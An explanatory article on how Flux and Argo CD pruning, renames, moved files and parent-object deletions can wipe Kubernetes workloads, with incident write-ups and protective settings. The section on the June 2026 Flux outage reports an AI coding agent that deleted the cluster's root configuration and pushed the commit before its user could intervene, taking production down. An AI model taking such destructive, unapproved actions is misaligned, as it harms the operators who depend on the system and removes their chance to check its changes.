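In an example from Flux's documentation, one Kustomization installs cert-manager, a program that obtains security certificates for websites, along with its CRDs. A separate Kustomization, `certs`, declares the certificate objects. If an agent drops the CRD for certificates from the cert-manager directory, Flux prunes the CRD, and Kubernetes then deletes the certificate objects that `certs` manages. This happens even if the agent never touches the `certs` directory and pruning is turned off for `certs`. Flux can't recreate those objects until the CRD is back, because the cluster no longer has that type. After that, it can restore the ones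 declared in Git but not any that people created by hand.

The type of the deleted object would be more useful to a reviewer than the number of deleted files, which is one in each of these commits, as it was for the Deployment. A team could add a pull request check that rejects any commit that removes a Namespace or a CRD. People rarely need to remove either, so the check should cause few interruptions.

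Narrower permissions also limit what Flux can delete. By default, Flux can delete cluster-wide objects, including Namespaces and CRDs. The team can set `serviceAccountName` in a Kustomization to make Flux use an account with fewer rights. If that account is confined to one Namespace, Flux can't delete a CRD or anything in another Namespace, even if a commit removes the manifest. In the cert-manager example, however, Flux needs the wider rights to install the CRDs, so this works best for ordinary applications like the shop.

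### Ory's outage

Ory, a company that provides login services to other businesses, had an outage of this kind. In a message in its public chat archive, Ory said its CI automation, the scripts that build and test code, had apparently removed three critical files that controlled how it synchronised application state across its Kubernetes clusters. Once the files were gone, the GitOps system treated all the pods as no longer needed and deleted them.

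No AI agent was involved, but the controller would have acted the same way if one had removed the files. The message doesn't name the files or explain why the automation removed them. Judging by the description, they may have declared objects like Applications rather than individual Deployments, which would explain how removing three files could take down every pod. Another member of the chat replied that he had recently done the same thing on an internal cluster, where Flux performed a cascading deletion. The Ory employee called such deletions the bane of GitOps but still preferred it to running shell scripts by hand.

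The message has no date, but the incident it describes had a different cause from the outage of 18 July 2023, for which Ory published a post-mortem. *Post-Mortem* (Naczyński, 2023) describes a Deployment manifest with a missing field. Argo CD picked up the manifest and ran preliminary steps that disabled the old version of the application, and then the new version couldn't start. The platform was down from 13:50 to 14:06 Central European Summer Time. No file had disappeared, so turning pruning off would not have prevented that outage.

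The three missing files were more likely part of an incident on 7 June 2023, which fits well, though the evidence is circumstantial. That morning a customer, some-oyster-69509 (2023), reported at 9:13 that he couldn't log in, and Ory announced a full recovery at 9:27. Four minutes later an Ory employee, high-optician-2097 (2023), promised to share a short summary once he had one, and the undated message begins with "TL;DR", as such summaries usually do.

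If the date is right, Ory recovered within about 15 minutes of the first complaint. That speed fits a case where the pods were replaceable and restoring the files was enough to bring them back. Ory planned to add locks or improve human review so that automation couldn't remove such files unnoticed. Both measures act before the commit reaches the watched branch, while someone can still check whether the deletion was intended.

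## What happens when a file is moved or renamed

With pruning on, a commit that moves a file can leave the cluster unchanged or delete the shop's database, depending on whether the controller still finds the same object in the same Application or Kustomization. The commit looks harmless in review because Git shows only the old and new paths if the file's contents are the same.

### How Kubernetes identifies an object

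Like the file path, the API version is not part of an object's identity, according to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*. Only the API group, type, Namespace and name identify an object. If an agent changes `networking.k8s.io/v1beta1` to `networking.k8s.io/v1` in a manifest, the manifest still describes the same object, because only the part before the slash is the group.

Kubernetes also gives every object it creates a UID, a generated string that it never uses again. If the controller deletes `db-data` and then creates it from the same manifest, all four attributes match but the UID is new, and Kubernetes treats the claim as a different object. Comparing the UID before and after a move therefore shows whether the object survived:

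```
kubectl get pvc db-data -n shop -o jsonpath='{.metadata.uid}'
```

### Moving a file within the watched directory

Suppose the agent sorts the shop's files into subdirectories and moves `database.yaml` and `database-claim.yaml` to `shop/database/`. Flux reads subdirectories too when it generates its list of manifests, so it finds both files and nothing changes. Argo CD reads only the top level of a plain directory unless the Application sets `recurse: true` under `directory`. Without that setting, the move removes the database from the desired state, and Argo CD prunes it.

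If the directory has a `kustomization.yaml`, both controllers build only what that file lists. Moving a manifest without updating its entry breaks the build because the listed file no longer exists, so the controller deletes nothing. But if an agent clears the error by removing the entry instead of correcting the path, the build succeeds without the manifest and the controller prunes the resource.

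Adding the first `kustomization.yaml` to a directory carries a similar risk. Flux recommends keeping this file in Git instead of letting the controller generate it. If an agent writes one for the shop and lists only four of the five manifests, the fifth drops out of the desired state even though the commit doesn't change that manifest. Flux suggests creating the file with `kustomize create --autodetect --recursive`, which avoids this mistake by building the list from the existing files.

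### Moving a file out of it

If the agent moves `database-claim.yaml` to an `archive` directory that no Application reads, the controller treats the move as a deletion. Reviewers may find this harder to spot than a deleted file, because the file is still in the repository and Git reports a rename. A check that counts deleted files would also miss it. A better check renders the directory the Application reads before and after the commit and compares the two lists of objects.

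Moving every manifest at once is safer in one respect, since Flux stops if the path no longer exists. But if the path exists and is empty, Flux doesn't treat that as a mistake and deletes everything, according to one participant in the Flux discussion thread *Upgrading to v2.0.1 safely*. Although Git doesn't store empty directories, the agent could leave a README behind, which would keep the path in place with no manifests in it. Renaming a directory can also do more damage if an ApplicationSet generates its Applications from directory names.

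### Moving a file to another Application

Now suppose the company wants to manage the database separately. The agent creates a directory `shop-data` with its own Application of the same name, and moves `database.yaml` and `database-claim.yaml` there. The repository as a whole still declares the same objects, but two Applications have to process the commit, and the order in which they sync matters:

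| Which syncs first | First sync | Second sync | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop-data` | Takes over the existing claim | `shop` finds nothing to prune | Same claim, same data |
| `shop` | Prunes the claim | `shop-data` creates a new claim | New claim, usually with an empty volume |

Argo CD settles ownership through the mark on each object. By default the mark is an annotation, and Argo CD's *Resource Tracking* gives its format, which for the claim would be:

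```
argocd.argoproj.io/tracking-id: shop:/PersistentVolumeClaim:shop/db-data
```

The first part is the Application's name. According to Argo CD's *Sync Options*, an Application by default applies every manifest it finds, even if another Application has already applied the same object. When `shop-data` syncs, it should therefore replace `shop` with its own name in the annotation, so `shop` no longer manages the claim. The documentation doesn't explicitly describe the two orders in the table, but they follow from these two rules.

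Older installations use a label that holds only the Application's name, and the handover works the same way. Red Hat's *Argo CD 3.0* gives copied labels as a reason for changing the default from the label to an annotation. The annotation also includes the name of the object it belongs to, so Argo CD doesn't prune a handmade copy such as `web-test`, whose annotation still names `web`.

Flux needs a check beyond its inventory, because after the move the claim is in the old inventory of `shop` but missing from the new list, which makes it a candidate for deletion in either order. Flux labels each object with the name and Namespace of the Kustomization that applied it, and it skips a deletion if the live object's labels name a different Kustomization. The clean order therefore works in Flux too. Even so, a team shouldn't rely on the labels alone, and Flux's *Frequently asked questions* gives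 turning pruning off as the first step in moving a manifest.

By default, neither controller makes the clean order more likely. A new commit triggers all the Kustomizations that use the same GitRepository, and a webhook does much the same for Argo CD's Applications. Argo CD's `PruneLast` option delays pruning until the rest of the same Application is healthy, but it doesn't wait for other Applications. In Flux, `dependsOn` can make `shop` wait for `shop-data`, though Flux's instructions don't use it.

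An agent may also copy the files without removing the originals. Both Applications then declare the database and, as FAUN.dev's *Failing the Sync When Two Applications Manage the Same Resource* describes, each reverts the other's changes. The objects carry the name of whichever Application synced last. If a colleague later deletes the duplicates in `shop`, the database survives only if `shop-data` was the last to sync.

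### What recreation restores

For the website, the wrong order causes only a short outage, because Kubernetes can rebuild the Deployment `web` from its manifest. A recreated Service keeps its internal network name but usually gets a new IP address. If the Service also had a public address, the outage can last longer, because records outside the cluster may still point to the old address.

When the controller recreates `db-data`, the storage class normally supplies a new, empty volume. Kubernetes deletes the old volume if its reclaim policy was Delete. If the policy was Retain, the old volume still exists but refers to the old claim by UID, so Kubernetes won't bind it to the new claim until somebody edits that reference. The database may start on the empty volume and pass its health checks.

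### Changing a name, prefix or Namespace

If an agent renames the persistent volume claim `db-data` to `orders-data`, the controller creates `orders-data` with an empty volume and requests the deletion of `db-data`. This happens whatever order the syncs run in.

Kubernetes keeps a claim until no pod is using it, so `db-data` remains while the StatefulSet's pod uses it. If the agent also updates the StatefulSet to use `orders-data`, the pod restarts on the empty volume. Kubernetes can then delete `db-data`, and the data is lost sooner than if the agent had left the StatefulSet unchanged.

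If the agent forgets the StatefulSet, the database keeps running on a claim that is waiting for deletion. Flux deletes objects in the background without holding up reconciliation, so the Kustomization can look healthy. When something replaces the pod, perhaps a routine machine upgrade weeks later, the old claim disappears and the new pod can't start. Kubernetes has no command to cancel a pending deletion, but anyone who notices in time can copy the data out while the pod is still running.

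The one-line `namePrefix` setting can rename almost every object in a Kustomization. Setting it to `eu-` adds that prefix to the objects' names, so Flux creates a second set of objects and prunes the first. The build also updates references between manifests, such as the claim named in the StatefulSet. The new database pod can therefore mount its new claim, but the disk is again empty.

Changing an object's Namespace has the same effect, because the Namespace is part of its identity. Flux's `targetNamespace` overrides the Namespace in every manifest, so editing it moves the whole shop. But Argo CD, according to its source code, uses the Application's destination Namespace only for manifests that don't specify one. The Deployment `web` specifies `namespace: shop`, so it would stay where it is.

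If `prune` is true, renaming the Kustomization object itself causes Flux to delete and recreate all of that object's workloads, even though none of their manifests has changed.

### InfluxData's outage

InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes how one wrong name deleted a production environment. The company runs InfluxDB Cloud, a hosted database for time-stamped measurements, on several Kubernetes clusters. It used Argo CD to manage the Argo CD Applications themselves, generated its YAML from templates, and kept all the objects for one application in a single file.

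An engineer opened a pull request that added several objects, including an Application and an AppProject (an object that groups Applications and limits what they can deploy). Both should have been named `app02-cluster01`, but an error in the company's automation named them `app01-cluster01`, and reviewers missed the wrong digit. An Application with that name already existed and ran the core workload of InfluxDB Cloud.

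After the merge, the file defined `app01-cluster01` twice, and Argo CD used the last definition. It would probably do the same today. In source code from May 2026, Argo CD groups the rendered objects by identity and keeps the last one in each group. It also records a warning about any duplicates, but the warning doesn't stop the sync.

Argo CD then deleted the core workload and started another one that the company didn't want on that cluster. InfluxData doesn't say exactly why replacing the definition led to the deletion, but the pruning rule probably explains it. The Application kept its name but now read the directory of `app02` instead of that of `app01`, so everything it had managed until then was missing from its new list, even though the files of `app01` hadn't moved.

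All API endpoints returned 404 errors, and customers couldn't read or write data. InfluxData's monitoring didn't detect the problem right away. The team first began to revert the pull request but stopped almost immediately, because Argo CD would have created a new instance without the old one's users, dashboards and customer data.

A Retain policy on the volumes had kept most of the data on disk. The team had to recreate the claims and other Kubernetes objects by hand and connect them to the old volumes before Argo CD could rebuild the rest. They started with etcd, which stored the metadata, because it was small. They then moved on to Kafka, which InfluxDB Cloud uses as a log of incoming writes. Kafka doesn't become ready until its leader is running, so they temporarily disabled its health checks and created its pods one at a time.

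Once Kafka was back, customers could write data again while the storage was still down. The team gave the components that handle writes more memory and more replicas, because client programs had saved up data during the outage and would send it all at once. The storage pods then downloaded their data from a backup and caught up from Kafka's log. The team turned Argo CD back on only then, to create whatever was still missing.

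Recovery took just under six hours from the merge, and InfluxData reports that it lost no data. Its explanation is not entirely consistent, because it says that all data was on retained volumes but also that the volumes of Zookeeper, which holds Kafka's metadata, were deleted. The Zookeeper data survived in an hourly backup. Afterwards, the company made sure that every volume in every environment had the Retain policy, which suggests that some had lacked it.

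No AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. An agent asked for a test version of the shop might copy the Application `shop`, change `path` to `shop-test` and leave `name: shop` unchanged.

### One object per file and FailOnSharedResource

InfluxData now stores each generated object in its own file and puts the object's identity in the file name, as in `v1.Service-(namespace).etcd.yaml`. Two definitions of the same object would have the same file name, so a pull request like the one that caused the outage would show an existing file being overwritten. In the old combined file, the new definition looked like an addition. Separate files also make an agent's work easier to review, since a missing object shows up as a missing file.

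File names don't catch every duplicate, because they include the API version and the same object can appear under two versions. InfluxData's tooling therefore also checks for duplicates while ignoring the version, and warns everyone before a change goes to review.

The company also set `FailOnSharedResource=true`, an Argo CD option that makes a sync fail if it finds an object that another Application has already applied. In Argo CD's source code, this check comes before the sync applies or deletes anything, so a sync that fails this check leaves the cluster unchanged.

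The option probably wouldn't have prevented this outage, although InfluxData presents it as protection against similar errors. It takes effect only when an object belongs to a different Application, and here both definitions were in the same file. The workload that Argo CD started was apparently new to the cluster, so it wouldn't have triggered the check either. The option would help if an agent gave the shop's test Application its own name but left `path: shop` unchanged, because it would stop the new Application from taking over the production objects.

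This safeguard against accidental takeovers can also block an intended move. If `shop-data` has the option on, its sync fails for as long as the claim is marked as belonging to `shop`, so it can't take over the claim before `shop` prunes it. Nothing stops `shop` from pruning the claim, after which `shop-data` can only create an empty one.

### Moving files safely

Flux gives a sequence of steps for moving a manifest between two Kustomizations. Gofman, in *Zero-Downtime Argo CD Migrations*, recommends similar precautions for Argo CD: turn pruning off first, do a dry run, and sync manually until the new owner has taken over. His guide is a practitioner's post and deals mainly with ApplicationSets, but the same precautions suit a single file. For the shop's database, the steps would be:

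1. Set `prune: false` on `shop` in a commit of its own. Wait until the setting has reached the cluster and check it there, in Flux with `flux export ks shop`.
2. Write down the UID of `db-data`. In Argo CD, also switch `shop` and `shop-data` to manual sync and remove `FailOnSharedResource` from `shop-data`.
3. Move the files in a second commit, without changing any name or Namespace.
4. Sync `shop-data` first. Check that it now owns the database, using `flux tree ks shop-data` or Argo CD's tracking annotation, and that the UID is the same.
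5. Sync `shop` and check that it no longer manages the database. In Argo CD, `argocd app sync shop --dry-run --prune` shows what pruning would delete.
6. Restore the original settings in a third commit.

The first commit, which changes the pruning setting, has to be separate because the controller may otherwise read the moved files before the new setting takes effect. An agent asked to reorganise a repository would probably put everything in one pull request, which looks complete to a reviewer but doesn't guarantee that order. An agent without access to the cluster, like HelixML's, can't do the checks between commits, so a person or a script has to do them.

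Flux also documents a narrower method, in which the user adds the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/prune: disabled` to the manifest before the move and changes it to `enabled` afterwards. Pruning stays on for everything else in the Kustomization. The annotation has to be on the live object before the file moves, so this method needs separate commits too.

These steps don't help with renaming a claim, because no object exists yet under the new name. The team has to declare `orders-data` alongside `db-data`, stop writes to the database, copy the data to the new claim and switch the StatefulSet to it. They can delete the old manifest once they have checked the copy. If customers never see the name, it is usually better not to change it.

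## Deleting an object that manages other objects

The Application `shop` and a Flux Kustomization are both Kubernetes objects with their own manifests. Teams with many of these objects often keep their manifests in Git too and let a parent object apply them. If a commit removes a child object's manifest, the controller can delete everything the child manages, even though the manifests for those workloads are still in the repository.

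### Parents and generators

Suppose the company also runs a blog and a payroll program. It could put one Application manifest for each in a directory called `root` and create a parent Application that reads this directory. Argo CD calls this arrangement "app of apps". Flux users do the same with Kustomizations. The top-level one, the root, is usually named `flux-system`, and its directory often contains its own manifest. The team can then change the root's settings through Git, but a commit can also remove the root.

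An ApplicationSet saves the team from writing each Application by hand, and Argo CD's *Cluster Bootstrapping* recommends it over app of apps. It has a generator, which produces a list, and a template, which Argo CD fills in once for each item. This one generates an Application for every directory under `apps`:

```yaml
apiVersion: argoproj.io/v1alpha1
kind: ApplicationSet
metadata:
  name: company
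  namespace: argocd
spec:
  goTemplate: true
  generators:
  - git:
      repoURL: <address of the Git repository>
      revision: main
      directories:
      - path: apps/*
  template:
    metadata:
      name: '{{.path.basename}}'
    spec:
      project: default
      source:
        repoURL: <address of the Git repository>
        targetRevision: main
        path: '{{.path.path}}'
      destination:
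        name: in-cluster
        namespace: '{{.path.basename}}'
      syncPolicy:
        automated:
          prune: true
          selfHeal: true
```

According to Argo CD, its ApplicationSet controller does nothing except create, update and delete Application objects. The application controller then creates, updates and deletes the workloads that each Application describes.

### From the parent to the workloads

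Whether the workloads survive usually depends on a finalizer. When somebody deletes an object that has one, Kubernetes records a deletion time on the object and waits for the responsible controller to clean up and remove the finalizer. Kubernetes then removes the object. In Argo CD, the finalizer `resources-finalizer.argocd.argoproj.io` makes the controller delete everything the Application manages, so it does not protect the workloads even though it delays the Application's removal.

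Argo CD's *Application Pruning & Resource Deletion* gives the order of events after someone deletes an ApplicationSet:

1. Kubernetes deletes the ApplicationSet.
2. Every generated Application has an owner reference, a field that names the ApplicationSet as its parent, so Kubernetes deletes the Applications too.
3. Each Application has the finalizer, so the application controller deletes its Deployments, Services, claims and other objects.

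The chain can also start at the second step. If the generator's list no longer includes `shop`, the ApplicationSet controller deletes only the `shop` Application, and the application controller then deletes its workloads.

If an Application is deleted without the finalizer, its workloads keep running, but nothing updates or repairs them. An ApplicationSet adds the finalizer to its Applications by default. In a handwritten Application, the author has to add it, and Argo CD's sample for app of apps includes it. Argo CD's *App Deletion* explains that the command `argocd app delete` adds the finalizer automatically, so leaving it out doesn't protect the workloads from every deletion. The option `--cascade=false` stops the command from adding it.

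The finalizer has a foreground and a background version, and both delete the workloads. Argo CD uses the foreground version by default, which removes the Application only after the workloads are gone, while the background version removes the Application first.

Anyone who wants to delete only the parent also has to check the finalizer on its children. The command `kubectl delete applicationset company --cascade=orphan` removes the ApplicationSet and keeps its Applications, but they still have the finalizer, so deleting one of them later also deletes its workloads. Before version 3.2, a user could open a parent Application in Argo CD's web interface, choose a "non-cascading" delete for one of its children and still lose the child's workloads. Red Hat recorded this problem in a request to change the behaviour.

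### Renaming one directory

Suppose an agent renames `apps/shop` to `apps/store`. The manifests' contents stay the same, and Git reports five renamed files. The generator's list now contains `store` instead of `shop`, so the ApplicationSet controller creates an Application called `store` and deletes the one called `shop`. Octopus Deploy's *Argo CD Finalizers* points out that the same happens when someone renames an Application directly. Argo CD deletes the old one and creates a new one, which causes downtime.

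The shop's manifests specify the Namespace `shop`, so both Applications define the same objects. As with a file that moves between Applications, the database's data is safe only if `store` syncs before Argo CD deletes the objects of `shop`, and nothing guarantees that order.

The order makes no difference in Argo CD's own sample, because that ApplicationSet builds the destination Namespace from the directory name. After the rename, any manifest that doesn't specify a Namespace declares a new object, and the old objects belong to the Application that Argo CD deletes. The sample also combines the directories with a list of clusters, so renaming one directory replaces an Application on every matching cluster.

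A mistake in the generator can affect every Application at once. nastacio warns in *Accident-Proofing Argo CD Deployments* that a typo in the Git revision can leave the generator with an empty list. With the default settings, Argo CD then deletes all the Applications and their workloads.

A team can see the new list before merging. Argo CD documents this command, which prints the names of the Applications an ApplicationSet would manage, without changing anything:

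```
argocd appset create --dry-run ./appset.yaml -o json | jq -r '.status.resources[].name'
```

To check an agent's pull request, the team would have to set `revision` in the test copy to the agent's branch. Otherwise the generator reads `main`, where the directory still has its old name.

### Why `prune: false` in the Application isn't enough

Setting `prune: false` in the Application `shop` doesn't protect its workloads from a commit that causes the Application itself to be deleted. The setting only controls what a sync does with objects that are missing from Git, and deleting the Application isn't a sync. Because of the finalizer, the application controller deletes everything the Application manages, including objects whose manifests are still in the repository.

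With app of apps, the team can set `prune: false` on the parent instead. According to Octopus Deploy, a commit can delete an Application only if its parent has pruning on. By default, an ApplicationSet deletes Applications that drop off its list even if its template sets `prune: false`, because that setting applies only inside each Application.

Unlike Argo CD, Flux by default uses a Kustomization's own `prune` field to decide what happens to its workloads when the Kustomization is deleted. With `prune: false`, the workloads stay. Someone who moves from Flux to Argo CD could easily assume that the same setting gives the same protection.

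| Object with `prune: false` | A commit removes `web-deployment.yaml` | A commit removes the child's own manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Child Application in Argo CD | The Deployment stays | The workloads go if the parent prunes and the child has the finalizer |
| Parent Application in Argo CD | The child's own setting decides | The child and its workloads stay |
| Child Kustomization in Flux | The Deployment stays | The workloads stay, even if the parent prunes the child |

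### The Flux outage of 29 June 2026

Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes an AI agent that removed the root of a production cluster. The author had been working with the agent for an hour, approving one fix after another. While investigating a service that failed to deploy, the agent noticed two blocks of YAML in different files that defined something with the same name. It took one for a duplicate and said it would remove it, then committed and pushed the change before the author could press Escape.

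The block defined `flux-system`, the root configuration. The post lists three commits:

| Time | Commit message |
|---|---|
| 12:12 | fix: add arc HelmRepository to flux-system kustomization |
| 12:15 | fix: remove duplicate flux-system kustomization and add timeout to arc |
| 12:19 | fix: restore flux-system kustomization accidentally removed |

The author objected almost immediately, but Flux had already processed the 12:15 commit. Pruning was on, so Flux deleted its own root. A listing of the cluster then showed only one of about a dozen services. The author immediately knew what had happened because they had once made the same mistake by hand.

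The post doesn't explain why the remaining block didn't prevent the root from being deleted. The block was presumably in a directory that the root didn't read. A block can appear twice in a repository but reach the controller only once, and an agent that searches the files for duplicates won't notice this unless it also renders the directory.

Restoring the file at 12:19 had no effect on the cluster by itself, because the Kustomization that pointed Flux to that directory was missing from the cluster. Someone had to apply the root configuration by hand before Flux could read the repository again and restore the rest. If an agent deletes `web-deployment.yaml`, a revert is enough, because the shop's Kustomization still exists and applies the restored file.

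The author reports that full recovery came about 11 minutes after noticing the problem and under two minutes after the fix landed. Nobody can have noticed before 12:15, so recovery came at about 12:26 at the earliest. If both figures are right, the manual step came at least five minutes after the restoring commit. A team that had replaced everyone's cluster access with Git access would have been stuck at that step. Such a team needs an emergency credential for the cluster and written instructions for applying the root.

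It isn't clear what happened to the workloads. The author writes that production was lost and that the cluster "deleted everything", but also describes the missing services as "frozen" and out of reach of the tools that manage them. According to Flux's documentation, deleting the root deletes the child Kustomizations, and each child with pruning on then deletes its workloads. If the root also managed Flux's own programs, as is common, Flux could have deleted them before they finished this clean-up. The author mentions a 90-second wait after the manual step and no lost data, which is consistent with workloads that kept running, although stateless programs can also restart that quickly.

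This is one person's account, and nobody has independently confirmed it, but it is the most direct evidence of an AI agent causing this kind of failure because it names the controller, the object and the commits. The agent could push to the branch Flux watched, so the author's attention was the only check on it.

### Adevinta's ApplicationSet incident

Adevinta, which runs classified-advertising websites, nearly lost the configuration of many clusters without any commit. Its platform team operated more than 30 Kubernetes clusters. Other teams kept their extra permissions and programs in their own Git repositories, and an ApplicationSet on a central "tooling" cluster combined a list of clusters with a list of those repositories. It got the second list by querying the company's GitHub server for repositories with a certain label.

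On 24 February, probably in 2024, that server was under maintenance and returned errors. One log line showed that the ApplicationSet controller had received text beginning with `<` where it expected a list, and the next read "generated 0 applications". Adevinta suspects that GitHub returned a web page marked as a successful response, which the controller took for an empty list, but calls the cause inconclusive. Because the controller combined clusters with repositories to generate Applications, having no repositories produced no Applications, and it began deleting the existing ones.

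The on-call engineer got an ordinary "out-of-sync" alert in the middle of the night and at first didn't think it critical. Then he saw that the Application in the Deleting state was the parent of all the others. The team stopped the spread by scaling the application controller down to zero. In a standard Argo CD installation the command would be:

```
kubectl scale statefulset argocd-application-controller -n argocd --replicas=0
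```

This works because finalizers keep an Application marked for deletion in place until the application controller has cleaned up. With that controller stopped, no more workloads are deleted, and the team could then list the Applications with a deletion time and work out the damage.

Some Applications on the destination clusters had already been deleted, but the permissions and other objects they managed were still there, which Adevinta calls luck. The documented defaults explain why. The ApplicationSet had added finalizers to the Applications it generated on the tooling cluster, so deleting those also deleted the Applications they managed on the destination clusters. These lower-level Applications had no finalizers, so deleting them left their objects in place.

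The engineers couldn't just restart the controller, because it would have resumed the deletions. With both controllers stopped, they removed the finalizers from the Applications and ApplicationSets on the tooling cluster, so that these objects could be deleted without deleting anything else. They then restarted the controllers, which regenerated the Applications and took over the objects still running.

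An alert for deletions would have made the night's first message clearer. Octopus Deploy recommends watching the application controller's logs for "Deleting resources", which appears when Argo CD starts deleting an Application's workloads. Adevinta's query for Applications with a deletion time could serve the same purpose.

### Settings that stop the chain

After the incident, Adevinta set `preserveResourcesOnDeletion: true` on all its ApplicationSets. Argo CD then leaves the finalizer off the generated Applications. If GitHub returned an empty list again, Argo CD would still delete those Applications, but not the objects they manage.

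A second setting, `applicationsSync`, limits what the ApplicationSet controller may do to Applications. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* lists four values. The default, `sync`, allows everything. With `create-update`, the controller can't delete an Application that is no longer on the list. With `create-only`, it can't change or delete Applications. With `create-delete`, it can delete Applications but not change them.

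These policies don't apply when someone deletes the ApplicationSet itself, because the owner references then trigger the deletion. The two settings therefore cover different cases:

| Setting on the ApplicationSet | `shop` drops off the list | Someone deletes the ApplicationSet |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Application and workloads go | Applications and workloads go |
| `preserveResourcesOnDeletion: true` | Application goes, workloads stay | Applications go, workloads stay |
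| `applicationsSync: create-update` | Application and workloads stay | Applications and workloads go |
| Both | Application and workloads stay | Applications go, workloads stay |

Using both is safer for anything that holds data, but it requires manual clean-up. After the agent's rename, `create-update` would leave the Application `shop` next to `store`, pointing to a path that no longer exists. Its syncs would fail, which wouldn't harm the workloads but would confuse anyone reading the dashboard.

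Both settings belong in the ApplicationSet's own `syncPolicy`:

```yaml
spec:
  syncPolicy:
    preserveResourcesOnDeletion: true
    applicationsSync: create-update
```

Guides disagree about this, and an agent could copy the wrong one. nastacio puts `preserveResourcesOnDeletion` directly under `spec`, while Akuity's *Properly Configuring preserveResourcesOnDeletion in Argo CD ApplicationSets* puts it in the template. The official documentation contradicts both. The team can settle the matter by looking at a generated Application, which should no longer have the finalizer:

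```
kubectl get application shop -n argocd -o jsonpath='{.metadata.finalizers}'
```

The `applicationsSync` value also needs checking. If an administrator started the ApplicationSet controller with the `--policy` option, that option takes precedence unless the administrator also allowed overrides.

Once the finalizer is gone, the team can safely rename `apps/shop` as long as the manifests keep their names and Namespaces. Argo CD deletes the old Application, the workloads keep running, and `store` takes them over at its next sync. As with any move, the protective setting has to be applied to the cluster before the rename.

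In Flux, one field on each Kustomization, `deletionPolicy`, controls what happens to the managed objects when the Kustomization is deleted. The default, `MirrorPrune`, follows the `prune` field. `Delete` removes the objects regardless of `prune`, and `WaitForTermination` removes them and waits, up to a time limit, until they are gone. `Orphan` leaves them in the cluster.

Setting `Orphan` on the root would probably have made the June outage much smaller. Flux would still have deleted the root, and someone would have had to apply it by hand, but the child Kustomizations and their workloads would have stayed in the cluster. `Orphan` on the root doesn't protect a child whose manifest disappears from the root's directory, because Flux removes that child through ordinary pruning. The child needs its own `Orphan` setting for its workloads to survive.

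Teams can also protect single objects against the deletion of their Application, with the Argo CD options `Delete=false` and `Delete=confirm`.

### Deletion hooks in Argo CD 3.3

A hook is an object, usually a short-lived program called a Job, that Argo CD runs at a set point. PostDelete hooks, available since version 2.10, run after the workloads have gone, which is too late for a backup. Argo CD (2025) announced that version 3.3 adds PreDelete hooks, which run before the workloads are deleted. According to InfoQ (2026), software engineer Peter Jiang explained in the announcement that users had previously relied on external scripts, manual clean-up or finalizers to prepare for a deletion. Argo CD's table of hooks for version 3.2 lists PostDelete but not PreDelete.

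The shop could add a Job with the annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/hook: PreDelete` that copies the database to storage outside the cluster. According to Argo CD's *Sync Phases and Waves*, Argo CD starts the Job when someone deletes the Application and waits for the Job to succeed. If the Job fails, Argo CD deletes none of the workloads and marks the Application with a `DeletionError`. It tries again after someone corrects the Job's manifest in Git. Deleting the failed Job by hand also lets the deletion continue, but without the backup.

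PreDelete hooks run only when the whole Application is deleted. If an agent deletes `database-claim.yaml` and Argo CD prunes the claim, the backup Job never starts. Argo CD finds the hook among the Application's manifests, so a commit that renames or removes the directory also removes the hook's manifest from that path. The documentation doesn't cover that case, so a team should try it on a test cluster before relying on the hook.

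The feature is also new. Argo CD's release notes list a fix in version 3.3.5 for hooks that didn't run after a sync if they were also set to run before and after deletion, and another in version 3.4.1 for deletion hooks with several values in one annotation.

### Who can edit the root

Argo CD's documentation treats app of apps as a tool for administrators. It advises letting only administrators push to the parent's repository and having them review every pull request there, because anyone who can create Applications in any project they choose effectively has administrator rights. The same restriction also limits accidental deletions. A team can keep the root in a separate repository and give the agent write access only to the workload directories. With this setup, the agent in the June outage could have reported the duplicate but not removed it.

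A separate repository gives less protection when the ApplicationSet reads directory names. The agent can delete an Application without touching the ApplicationSet by renaming `apps/shop`, the directory it has permission to edit.

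## Self-healing: what it restores and what it undoes

Auto-sync responds to a new commit, and self-healing responds to a change in the cluster. Self-healing reverts changes that people make outside Git, whether those changes cause damage or repair it, because the controller treats Git as correct in both cases.

### When Argo CD and Flux reapply the desired state

In Argo CD, self-healing works only while auto-sync is on. With auto-sync alone, Argo CD syncs once for each combination of a commit and the Application's parameters. If somebody then deletes the Deployment `web`, the Application becomes OutOfSync, but Argo CD doesn't sync that commit again. The Deployment stays missing until another commit reaches `main`. Even a README correction is enough, unless the team has told Argo CD which paths matter to the Application.

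With `selfHeal: true`, Argo CD syncs the same commit again and reapplies the objects that differ from it. It doesn't wait for the next Git poll, because it watches the Kubernetes API for changes.

Argo CD's delay before self-healing starts at 2 seconds by default, triples after each repair and stops growing at 300 seconds (a backoff), according to the *argocd-application-controller Command Reference* for version 3.5. Argo CD's source code from May 2026 has the same values. Argo CD's page on auto-sync still gives a delay of 5 seconds, which was the default in version 2.9, according to *argocd application controller*. The 2026 code uses the old fixed delay only if an administrator sets the backoff's starting value to zero, so changing `--self-heal-timeout-seconds` by itself has no effect.

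Argo CD counts the delay from the end of the previous sync, not from the moment someone changes the cluster. With the default values, the source code gives these waits:

| Self-healing attempt since the last new commit | Minimum wait after the previous sync |
|---|---|
| First | None |
| Second | 2 seconds |
| Third | 6 seconds |
| Fourth | 18 seconds |
| Fifth | 54 seconds |
| Sixth | 162 seconds |
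| Seventh and later | 300 seconds |

If the previous sync ended more than five minutes ago, the next repair starts without a backoff delay, however many repairs came before. The backoff slows a loop of repeated repairs, but it doesn't give an engineer time to try a manual fix.

A failed sync also stops self-healing. If an agent commits a manifest that Kubernetes rejects, Argo CD retries the sync a limited number of times and then stops trying to sync that commit. If someone then deletes `web`, it stays missing until a new commit arrives or a person starts a sync.

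Flux repairs drift at its next check, so the delay depends on the Kustomization's `interval`. The shop's interval is 10 minutes. Flux's recommended production settings use an hour, with the comment "undo kubectl edits every hour". A person can trigger the check early with `flux reconcile kustomization shop`.

| Configuration | How long `web` stays missing after a manual deletion |
|---|---|
| Argo CD with auto-sync only | Until the next commit |
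| Argo CD with self-healing | Usually a few seconds |
| Flux with `interval: 10m` | Up to 10 minutes, or until the next commit |
| Flux with `interval: 60m` | Up to an hour, or until the next commit |

### When Git is correct

Suppose an engineer types `kubectl delete deployment web -n shop` in the wrong terminal window. The manifest is still in Git, so the controller recreates the Deployment without anyone stepping in, and Kubernetes starts three new pods. Customers see errors until the pods are ready. If the engineer had deleted the PersistentVolumeClaim `db-data` instead, the controller would have recreated it too, but usually with an empty volume.

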